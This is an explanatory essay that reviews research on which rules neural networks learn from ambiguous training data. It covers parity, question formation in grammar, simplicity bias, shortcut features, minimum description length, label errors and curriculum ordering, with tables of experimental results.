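More training data does not always help a transformer learn parity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small MLPs and transformers on strings of d bits, where a hidden half of the bits determined the label. Each model trained for at most 10,000 steps of 256 examples each. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures reliably learned the rule for d = 16, despite seeing only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. With ten times as many examples, the MLP could learn the rule for d = 22, but the transformer did worse than it had with 8,000.

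The explanation is that a larger dataset leaves less time for each example. Paren therefore ran a second set of experiments in which the number of steps grew with the dataset, so that the transformer always saw each example about 320 times. These are the results for d = 18, where chance is 50%:

| Training examples | Passes in 10,000 steps | Training / test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training / test accuracy, 320 passes |
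|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the answers. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it had not learned even the training data, but it learned the rule perfectly when trained for ten times as many steps. The two settings are identical for 8,000 examples, so the five-point gap between their test accuracies gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

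Repetition does not explain the whole slowdown. For d = 22, again with about 320 passes through the data, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Test accuracy still rose from 59.7% to 70.2%. When every example was new, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps could not learn the rule for d = 12 or more. Training mostly on a tenth of the data and then switching to all of it worked better than using the full dataset throughout.

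Paren also made some labels wrong, which transformers handled better than MLPs. Transformers did worse with long strings, where MLPs gained more from extra data. In another test, five short parity rules each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, and a longer one predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 examples, both architectures reached about 99.9% training accuracy but generally failed to use the perfect rule once it involved strings of ten or more bits. Unlimited fresh examples helped the MLP, while the transformer often did worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs and used different training settings, so we can't attribute all these differences to architecture.

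### Which intended rules these biases favour

A preference for low degree or low sensitivity helps when the right answer depends on a few features and stays the same under most small changes to the input. Many practical tasks are like this. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a text often depends on only a few of its words.

These preferences make a network less likely to learn rules that combine many inputs, such as the parity of a long list, and rules with a condition that training never triggers, such as the one about sarcasm. For some intended rules, the effect depends on which preference the network has. In the opening example, a preference for low degree would help a network learn the sum but not OR, and a preference for low sensitivity would do the opposite.

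Trainers who know something about the intended rule can sometimes change which rule is easiest to learn. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on a rule that treated all 15 positions alike, and added a penalty whenever shuffling the bits changed its answer. The penalty cut the transformer's average squared error on unseen strings from 8.14 to 0.95. They also taught an MLP the parity of 30 bits by starting with strings that contained at most one 1 and gradually allowing more. The same network failed without this ordering, even with 100,000 examples. Ordering the strings this way takes advantage of the preference for low degree, but it requires correct labels for the strings with many 1s.

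If a transformer writes out the parity of the bits so far as an intermediate step, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays low however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained this way remained stable under small changes to their weights even for strings of around 300 bits. People can also label each step reliably, even when the whole string is too long for them to judge at a glance.

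## Two grammar rules that fit the same English questions

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an *auxiliary verb*, such as "can", "will" or "does", to the front. At least two rules describe this. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires working out how the words group into phrases. The rules often agree:

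| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The dog will bark. | Will the dog bark? | Will the dog bark? |
| The dog will chase the cat that can swim. | Will the dog chase the cat that can swim? | Will the dog chase the cat that can swim? |
| The dog that can swim will bark. | Can the dog that swim will bark? | Will the dog that can swim bark? |

They differ in the last row because the relative clause "that can swim" describes the subject, so its auxiliary comes before the main clause's. English speakers follow the hierarchical rule.

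The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with a bias towards rules based on sentence structure, because they all learn the hierarchical rule even though they rarely hear questions like the last one. This is the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. Some critics reply that children do hear such questions. Others think a more general bias, such as a preference for simplicity, could explain why children learn the hierarchical rule. Researchers can choose every sentence a neural network is trained on, which they can't do for a child.

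### Recurrent networks

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on 120,000 examples from a small artificial version of English. A marker after each statement indicated whether to repeat it or turn it into a question. The question examples never had a relative clause on the subject, so both rules fit them. The statements to repeat did include such clauses, because otherwise the training data would also have fit a grammar in which subjects never have them.

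The researchers tested six network designs on two versions of the language, with 100 random starting points for each combination. They then had the networks turn statements with a relative clause on the subject into questions, and checked whether the first word was the main auxiliary. Only one design, a *GRU* (a relative of the LSTM) with attention, strongly preferred the main auxiliary. Most LSTMs moved the first auxiliary, although one LSTM with attention followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly.

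All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often when the language included subject-verb agreement. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", the second auxiliary is "do" because it agrees with "walruses", even though "newt" is closer. Agreement therefore gives a clue to the sentence's structure.

Representing a feature is not enough to make a network use it, since many of the networks that moved the wrong auxiliary had the information they needed to move the right one. McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the main auxiliary from each network's internal summary of a sentence. This worked for every design except the simplest recurrent network with attention.

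*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), a larger study of more than 3,500 networks, added a second task, changing verbs from the past tense to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "swim". The training examples again fit both rules. The table shows how often networks followed the hierarchical rule on sentences where the two rules give different answers, as medians over 100 runs.

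| Network | Questions | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with location-based attention | 5% | 0% |
| GRU with location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network with content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| Tree network, correct sentence structure | 99% | 94% |
| Tree network, incorrect sentence structure | 5% | 7% |

The GRU used the nearest noun in the other task, so its success with questions did not come from a general preference for hierarchical rules. Part of the explanation seems to be that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's values can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count positions in a sentence. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its score on questions from 5% to 43%, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

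The tree network combines words in an order set by a diagram of the sentence's structure. It followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, but only when the researchers supplied the correct diagrams. Its design favoured the hierarchical rules but did not prevent it from learning the linear ones when the training data required them. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do may require built-in syntactic structure, at least when learning from text alone.

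### More pretraining, different preferences

Pretraining can also make a model prefer one rule over another. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained 12 versions on one million to one billion words each and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 30 billion.

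The researchers then trained each model to sort sentences into two groups. Each of the 20 tasks paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second group had neither property. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties. A score of 1 meant a model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 meant it always followed the surface feature.

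Models with little pretraining could learn to classify sentences by the linguistic features when the training data left no alternative, but they preferred the surface features when the data were ambiguous. Only the published model preferred the linguistic features with some regularity. Its pretraining text also included news and web pages, which the other versions were not trained on, so the amount of text was not the only difference.

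Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to that rule. Pretraining could therefore make a model easier to switch even where it did not change which rule the model learned.

### Predicting every word

In an early study of transformers, *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) found a strong preference for linear rules. Two years later, Murty and colleagues found that transformers could switch to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training examples.

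*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to the training objective. The earlier study had scored networks only on the output, here the question. Murty and colleagues had used *language modelling*, which trains a network to predict every word, including those in the original statement.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, with five runs of each. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on ordinary test sentences. On questions that distinguish the rules, models trained with language modelling averaged about 75%, and some runs reached 100%. The closest alternative used a similar network but calculated the training loss only on the output. With 12 layers, it averaged 60%, and three of its five runs reached 100%. GRUs trained with language modelling also learned the hierarchical rule,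 which weakens the case that a network needs built-in sentence structure to learn it.

The difference probably arises because a model needs grammar to predict a statement but not to repeat one. After "the walruses that the newt does confuse", a model can correctly rate "do" as more likely than "does" only if it connects the next verb with "walruses".

The same network can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues looked for them by switching off some of a transformer's *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention, without changing any weights. After 15,000 training steps, one network correctly answered 30% of the questions that distinguish the two rules. With one set of heads switched off it answered all of them correctly, and with another set switched off it answered none, while still handling ordinary questions. Both subnetworks persisted through most of training. When the researchers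 added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

The researchers found the hierarchical subnetwork by using 100 hard examples with correct answers. Trainers don't have such examples, so they can't yet use this method to extract the intended rule.

### Comparing whole grammars

"Move the first auxiliary" sounds simpler than "move the auxiliary of the main clause". Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the second rule can be the simpler one when a model must predict whole sentences, because a hierarchical grammar, which groups words into phrases, describes them more compactly. It can define a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object, while a grammar that builds sentences strictly from left to right has to repeat the definition.

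They tested this idea on subject–verb agreement, since pairs of statements and questions would need more complicated grammars. Each of their two main grammars generates 180 sentence types, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The hierarchical grammar needs 38 rules and the linear one needs 63. They trained the transformer only on the 120 types that both grammars can generate.

The researchers also considered a grammar that lists the training types and one that lets any kind of word follow any other. They scored each grammar by adding its log prior probability, which is lower for larger grammars, to the log probability it gives the data. Like MDL, this trades off the size of the grammar against its fit to the data. Scores closer to zero are better.

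| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the linear grammar fits slightly better, but the hierarchical grammar is more probable overall because it is smaller. The gap of 229 in natural log probability means odds of about 10⁹⁹ to 1 in its favor. A transformer trained on this dataset made the main verb agree with its real subject almost every time.

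With only 12 types, the transformer showed no preference between the rules. The hierarchical grammar still beats the linear one on this dataset, by odds of about 24 million to one, so those two scores alone would have given the wrong prediction. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the best grammar for the small dataset is the one that allows any order, which implies nothing about agreement. That explanation is plausible, but two datasets are a weak test. The researchers also chose the prior themselves, although the same grammars won the key comparisons under 49 combinations of its settings. They describe the result as a correlation and don't claim that transformers contain these grammars.

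### The Bayesian Occam factor

A hypothesis can also lose probability by being flexible, even if its prior is no lower. The probabilities it gives to all possible data sets must add up to one, so if it allows more data sets, it must give less to each on average. Suppose one grammar generates 100 sentences with equal probability, and another generates the same 100 plus 900 more, also with equal probability. If we observe ten sentences, all from the shared 100, the first grammar gives each of them ten times the probability that the second does, so the data favour the first by 10¹⁰ to 1.

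For a hypothesis M with adjustable numbers θ, the probability of the data D is an average over all their possible values:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ.

A flexible hypothesis may fit the data very well at its best setting, but most of its other settings fit badly and lower its average fit. This penalty is called the *Bayesian Occam factor*.

This factor is the same for the linear and hierarchical rules themselves, since both give the training questions a probability of 1 given the statements. Fit can differ only if the learner also predicts the statements, as in language modelling, or chooses between families of rules.

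Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers apply such a penalty to examples in a prompt, with their weights fixed. They used *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, which is one in a first-order chain and three in a third-order chain. Every first-order chain is also a third-order chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference.

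The transformer trained on sequences from new random chains, half of them first-order and half third-order. On a sequence from an unseen first-order chain, its predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. On a sequence from a third-order chain, they matched how often each symbol had followed the last three symbols. So the transformer used the simpler family when it was sufficient, even though the larger family could also explain the sequence.

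A small example shows how the penalty works. Suppose a sequence of As and Bs contains each of the eight possible three-letter runs ten times, and an A follows each run five of those times. The best first-order and third-order chains both give every next letter a probability of one half, so they fit equally well. If we average over all chains of each kind, with a uniform prior on each probability, the first-order family gives these 80 letters a probability of about 2^(−84.7) and the third-order family about 2^(−91.5). The letters are therefore about 110 times more probable under the first-order family.

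First-order and third-order chains were equally common in training, so frequency doesn't explain why the transformer preferred first-order chains. But its preference depended on the training mixture. If it had trained only on random third-order chains, the best strategy would have been to treat every sequence as third-order.

Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples that fit two rules: copying the first bit, or taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. It consistently copied the first bit. This fits the same account, although copying may also have been more common in GPT-4's training data.

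### Mixed data and unstable runs

The comparison of grammars picks one grammar for each dataset. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, object that it therefore doesn't explain why models trained on the same data learn different rules, or why the hierarchical rule often appears late in training. They studied how the rule a model learns depends on the statements it repeats.

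They trained transformers as language models, using 50 random *seeds* for each dataset. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every model answered ordinary questions perfectly. When the data contained only questions, or questions plus statements with no relative clause on the subject, no model learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements to repeat had a relative clause on the subject, the models strongly tended to follow it.

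Mixtures gave less predictable results. Replacing 1% of the statements that had a clause on the subject with ones that didn't made models noticeably less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. When only 1% had such a clause, models consistently learned the linear rule. Removing that last 1% left accuracy near 25%, which is chance with four auxiliaries. Those models had learned to form ordinary questions but didn't extend either rule to the unfamiliar sentences.

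In many runs on mixed data, accuracy on the distinguishing questions swung up and down throughout training, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100% on the distinguishing questions. The results also depended on the variety of sentence structures. When all the statements had a relative clause on the subject, models trained on fewer than five structures applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen in training. Training was unstable with five to 20 structures and reliably led to the hierarchical rule with 50 or more.

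### When only the seed differs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined 79 transformers that differed essentially only in their random seeds. All of them formed ordinary questions perfectly. On questions where the two rules give different answers, the models fell into two clusters, one for each rule. The study's figures imply that about 53 models leaned towards the hierarchical rule and 26 towards the linear one.

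So the data, architecture and training method together did not determine which rule the model learned. The split of 53 to 26 still shows a bias of about two to one, which is what a one-bit difference in description length would produce if training sampled rules in proportion to a simplicity prior.

Variation between seeds also makes small experiments unreliable. At the rate in this group, five runs would all follow the same rule only about one time in seven. An average accuracy of 75% could come from a mixture of perfect runs and poor ones, even if no single model scored 75%. If training is unstable, the result can also depend on when training stops. Trainers who test only ordinary questions would not detect this variation.

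Li and colleagues found a feature inside the models that partly predicted which rule they had learned. In 59 of the 79 models, an attention head focused on the main auxiliary while the model processed ordinary questions. About 76% of these models leaned towards the hierarchical rule, compared with about 40% of the others. Disabling the heads changed accuracy on the distinguishing questions by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads probably didn't cause the models to follow that rule.

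In a second experiment, the researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. The models could check either that a sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. Both rules fit the training data, but they give different answers for a sequence such as "())(". Eighteen single-layer models instead judged the test sequences by their first bracket. That rule misclassifies half of the negative training examples, yet these models classified at least 99% of ordinary examples correctly. They must have used one method on familiar sequences and another on unfamiliar ones, so a model's behaviour on hard inputs need not follow any rule that fits its training data.

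A penalty on large weights, which might seem to favour simpler rules, pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting.

### Which sentences count as training data?

One objection to these experiments is that the data aren't neutral. The question examples fit both rules, but statements such as the one about the walruses contain evidence that English is hierarchical. If the statements count as training data, a model that learns the hierarchical rule may be following that evidence rather than a built-in preference. Qin and colleagues' results strengthen the objection, because no seed learned the hierarchical rule without the relevant statements.

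One reply is that learners are entitled to use such evidence. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier argued in 2011 that an ideal learner who hears speech addressed to children would choose a hierarchical grammar for the language as a whole, and could then apply it to questions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites Ahuja and colleagues' results as an example of this indirect learning.

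But evidence from one part of a language helps with another only if the learner connects them. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs on both questions and verb tenses, with clear evidence for the hierarchical rule in only one task. Clear evidence about tense did not help with questions, where the networks chose the main auxiliary just 1% of the time even after the researchers made the two kinds of sentence more alike. Clear evidence about questions raised the hierarchical score for tense to 99%, but the question data also contained direct evidence about agreement, so the networks probably did not transfer an abstract rule.

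The training objective matters for the same reason. Ahuja and colleagues used the same sentences with different objectives, and only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule, so the sentences alone cannot explain the result. The objective determines which parts of each sentence the model has to predict, and so which evidence affects its weights.

Evidence from real speech to children is mixed. Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that pretraining on such speech biased transformers toward a hierarchical rule, and that this took far less text than pretraining on Wikipedia. But Yedetore and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, found that networks trained on child-directed speech tended to follow a linear rule. Children also hear intonation and see what people are talking about, which transcripts leave out.

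The statements are useful to trainers even if they make the experiment less neutral. A statement whose subject contains a relative clause is an unlabelled hard input, because the training data never include the corresponding question. Learning to predict such statements led many models to the intended rule for questions. This worked because verb agreement and question formation depend on the same sentence structure. Unlabelled hard inputs may help less when a model can predict them without learning anything the intended rule requires.

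## When a shortcut costs fewer bits than the full rule

Under two-part minimum description length (MDL), a short rule that makes mistakes can give a shorter total description than a longer rule that is always right. For example, the rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year could do so when 1900 was its only exception. The number of bits needed to state a rule is fixed, but the number needed to correct its mistakes grows with the number of examples, so which rule gives the shorter total can depend on the amount of training data.

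Suppose each example has one of two labels. A shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right on 95% of examples, while the full rule takes 500 bits and is always right. Anyone who uses the shortcut must also record where it fails. An efficient code does this in an average of

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.2864 bits per example.

For n examples, the total is 10 + 0.2864n bits with the shortcut and 500 bits with the full rule. The full rule therefore has the smaller total when n exceeds 490/0.2864, or about 1,711 examples. The shortcut's total is 296 bits for 1,000 examples and 869 bits for 3,000.

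| Shortcut's accuracy in training | Cost of its errors per example | Examples before the full rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 bits | 604 |
| 95% | 0.286 bits | 1,711 |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 6,065 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | about 43,000 |
| 100% | 0 bits | never |

The last row applies when the training data contain only easy examples and the shortcut is right on all of them. The shortcut stays 490 bits shorter than the full rule however many easy examples the trainers add. Suppose the 5% of examples on which the shortcut fails are hard questions that people can't label reliably. Trainers who drop these questions get cleaner labels, but they also remove all the evidence against the shortcut.

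### Networks that ignore the better feature

Neural networks can rely on a shortcut even when they could learn a better rule from the same amount of data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by placing a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers trained on these images used only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change their answers, although one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

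Another of their experiments closely resembles the worked example. Each input was a list of 50 numbers. The sign of one number predicted the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly, but through a more complicated pattern of seven alternating bands. Networks relied only on the 95% feature and got about 95% of new examples right. When the researchers removed that feature, networks trained on the same number of examples got every new example right.

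The two-part code offers one explanation. If the two labels are equally common, listing them takes one bit per example, so a 500-bit rule gives a shorter code than the list after 500 examples. But it gives a shorter code than the 95% shortcut only after 1,711 examples. Between 500 and 1,711 examples, a learner would adopt the full rule only if the shortcut were unavailable.

This can't be the whole explanation, because most of Shah and colleagues' networks fitted over 99% of their training examples. They must have memorised most of the cases in which the shortcut failed. Under MDL, each memorised exception adds bits to the description length, but ordinary training has no explicit penalty for memorising. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, little training error remains to move it towards the better rule.

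### Predicting when a network will switch

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether MDL can predict how much data a network needs before it switches features. The task is to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit is less than five. The images come from two *environments* with opposite colour codes, so red goes with high digits in one and with low digits in the other.

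In the first test, three quarters of the images come from one environment, so colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The digit's shape always predicts the label but is harder to learn. The minimum description length (MDL) principle therefore predicts that a network will use colour when it has little data and shape when it has more.

To calculate where the switch should happen, the researchers needed a description length for each rule. They used *prequential coding*, which doesn't require writing down the network's weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks, and both have the images. Alice sends the labels in batches, encoding each batch using the predictions of a network trained on the earlier ones. Bob decodes them by training his copy in the same way. The early labels take more bits because the network predicts them badly. The rule's length is the number of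 bits Alice sends beyond what the fully trained network would need to encode the same labels. For example, if a network guesses 400 binary labels at chance and then predicts perfectly, its rule takes 400 bits.

Yang and colleagues call this excess the *regret*. In their experiments on two standard sets of photographs, the regret correlated at over 0.9 with the gap between a network's training and test performance.

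Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule by training networks on images in which only one feature was informative. They then trained ordinary networks on images with all the features and recorded the dataset size at which the networks changed which feature they mainly relied on. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable led networks to switch to shape sooner, as the theory predicts. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

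Under this measure, a rule is "short" if the network can learn it from few examples, so the measure doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The theory does predict what happens when features compete, given how quickly a network learns each one separately. The evidence comes from small networks with two hidden layers, because estimating a single description length requires training many networks from scratch.

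### When less data is safer

In Marty and colleagues' second test, the two environments are equally common, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. The researchers also made 15% of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts at most 85% of them. One edge of each image has a small pattern that identifies its environment, with 50 possible patterns for each. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can use them to select the right colour code and predict every label, including the wrong ones, because the researchers chose the colours to match the labels. This rule would fail in a new environment.

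Networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes. As the dataset grew further, they switched to colour and the patterns, so more training data made them less reliable in new environments. Adding patterns delayed the switch because the network had more to memorise.

The same arithmetic gives the range of dataset sizes in which the intended rule has the lowest total. Suppose a colour shortcut takes 10 bits and predicts 75% of the labels, the intended shape rule takes 500 bits and predicts 85%, and a rule based on the patterns takes 5,000 bits and predicts all of them. The shape rule has the lowest total only between about 2,430 and 7,380 examples. Trainers would struggle to calculate this range in practice because they would have to know the competing rules in advance.

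Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe complex rules, though it could do this for an unintended rule as well as the intended one.

### Changing the mix of examples

The number of bits a rule takes doesn't fully determine whether a network learns it. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five numbers is odd. As a shortcut, a model could check whether the largest number is odd. For each setting, the table shows how many of 30 runs produced a model that, at some point in training, correctly answered all 2,048 test questions on which the shortcut fails.

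| Training examples on which the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Under the two-part code, the intended rule should have its largest advantage in the first row, where the shortcut is no better than guessing. The one-layer models fit this pattern, but the two-layer models show the reverse. The training set had 16,384 examples, so even if the shortcut were 90% accurate, correcting its errors would take about 7,700 bits. Describing a rule as simple as adding five numbers should take fewer bits than that, yet none of the 30 one-layer models with a single attention head learned it.

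Chou and Hoang explain the reversal by how training proceeds. When the shortcut is right on 90% of examples, a network soon learns those examples, and they then have little effect on its weights. The remaining 10% produce gradients roughly 9 to 17 times as large. These gradients can reorganise a two-layer network around the intended rule, while a one-layer network usually stays with the shortcut. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. The change was also fragile. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer models reached the intended rule at 90%, but 15 of these later lost it.

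Training time complicates data-size thresholds too, since more data can slow a transformer's learning, as Paren found with parity.

Another approach is to repeat the examples that a model learns late. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, used a small language model to find mathematics examples whose loss stayed high, then gave larger models more examples of that kind. This raised accuracy by up to 18% relative to ordinary training. In the two-part code, a shortcut's errors become more frequent, so encoding them takes more bits. But the repeated examples need correct answers, so trainers couldn't use this method on questions that nobody can label.

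### Penalising bits instead of large weights

If ordinary training doesn't penalise complexity in bits, one option is to add a penalty that does. Standard penalties, known as *regularisation*, instead discourage large weights. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and L2 adds up their squares. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared both with a penalty equal to the number of bits needed to describe the network.

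They measured a weight's complexity by the number of bits needed to write it as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes many more bits. L1 and L2 regularisation would penalise 0.1 more heavily because it is larger, even though a tiny weight with many digits can store a lot of memorised data.

The researchers chose six artificial languages, including balanced brackets and a simple fragment of English. For each, they had a network whose predictions exactly matched the true probability of every next symbol. They put this network into a population of random ones and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the networks with the best scores. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the best possible value for four of the languages.

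| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run of a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Balanced brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Balanced brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Simple English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The other methods moved away from the exact networks because a finite sample rarely matches the true probabilities exactly. Suppose a language ends each run of a's with probability 3/10, but in a sample of 1,000 choices the run ended 310 times. Changing the network's probability to 31/100 fits the sample better, so training on fit alone favours the change. But the better fit saves only about a third of a bit over the whole sample, while writing 31/100 instead of 3/10 takes at least six more bits. An MDL penalty counts both, so it favours keeping 3/10.

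Gradient descent had the same problem. Abudy and colleagues started training from the exact solution for each of three languages, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or neither. Every run moved away from that solution and did slightly or moderately worse on the test strings.

The MDL penalty didn't always keep the exact solution either. For two kinds of brackets, the exact network took 579 bits. The search replaced it with a 327-bit network that needed only nine more bits to encode the training data but made worse predictions on the test strings. The trade-off is the same as in the worked example, and here the approximation took fewer bits in total. An MDL penalty discourages memorisation, which helps when the intended rule is compact, but it would still select a shortcut that takes fewer bits overall.

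These experiments show which networks each penalty favours, but not whether training could find the exact ones from scratch, because the search started from a copy of one. The bit count also changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly, which makes the method hard to apply to large models.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

In the cases so far, either the full rule was right on every example or the label errors were deliberate. Real training data contain mistakes, and under MDL their pattern should matter. A learner must memorise each random mistake, but if the mistakes all follow from one false rule, it can describe that rule once and use it everywhere.

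In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea by training transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the incorrect solutions contained random errors. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

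When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, a modest preference. When the errors followed one coherent false rule, it assigned 48.8%, or 49.3% when the two solutions had the same length, so it did not favor the correct one. Smaller models did not favor the correct solution on these problems, though some did on a second set.

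These figures compare the correct solution with all the errors the generator could have produced. A more common test, which gave 87.4% for the same model, compares it with one error at a time. That test can be misleading. If a model assigns 50% probability to the right answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the right answer wins every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely.

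The results don't establish that compression causes the preference for correct answers. If it did, making the false rule longer should increase the correct answer's share. Krestnikov tested false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and the correct answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. Krestnikov therefore withdraws an earlier claim that the preference depends on description length. The 55.6% result is also an exception to the main finding, because the model favoured the truth even though the false rule was coherent.

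Making the errors predictable had a clearer effect. In models with 474 million weights, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the error was chosen at random, but 43.4% when one visible digit in the problem determined the error. The correct answer still ranked above the error that the digit selected, so this result doesn't show that the models had learned the false rule.

Frequency also mattered. When 60% of solutions followed the coherent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. When each problem instead had four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, models still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the data.

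Human errors are often systematic because people share misconceptions. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and one misconception, which takes 100 bits to describe, accounts for all of these errors. A learner that follows the truth needs about 0.286 bits per example to encode the errors. Adding the misconception to its rule makes those bits unnecessary, so it shortens the total description after about 350 examples. Further labels from the same people then favour the wrong answers even more strongly. A majority vote among labellers would remove many scattered errors but keep a mistake that most of them share.

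If people answer all the easy questions correctly, encoding the misconception takes 100 extra bits and saves none. Minimising bits therefore favours leaving out this exception, although a rule that predicts people's answers in general may take few bits for other reasons.

### Teaching the simple rule first

The order of the examples affects real learners, but the two-part code doesn't account for it. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of eight insects into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as wing shape, correctly classified six of the insects, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers also trained a small neural network on the exact sequence of pictures each person saw.

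Everyone saw each insect equally often over five blocks of training, but the order differed between groups. One group began with only insects that followed the rule, and the share of exceptions rose to half by the last block. Another group saw a constant mixture, and a third saw the exceptions gradually disappear. The table shows how many had learned both the rule and its exceptions at the final test.

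| Exceptions during training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually added | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Mixed in throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Gradually removed | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Simple examples strongly entrenched the simple rule at first. In the second block, 87.5% of the people who had started without exceptions followed only the rule. Networks trained in the same order applied the rule to the exceptions too, so their accuracy on the exceptions fell to 21.7%, far below chance. As exceptions became more common, most of the people learned them, and more people succeeded in this group than in the group that saw a constant mixture.

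Some of these differences could reflect what learners had seen most recently. To check, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network the same extra block of mixed examples at the end. The advantage of gradually adding exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points, but the disadvantage of removing them disappeared.

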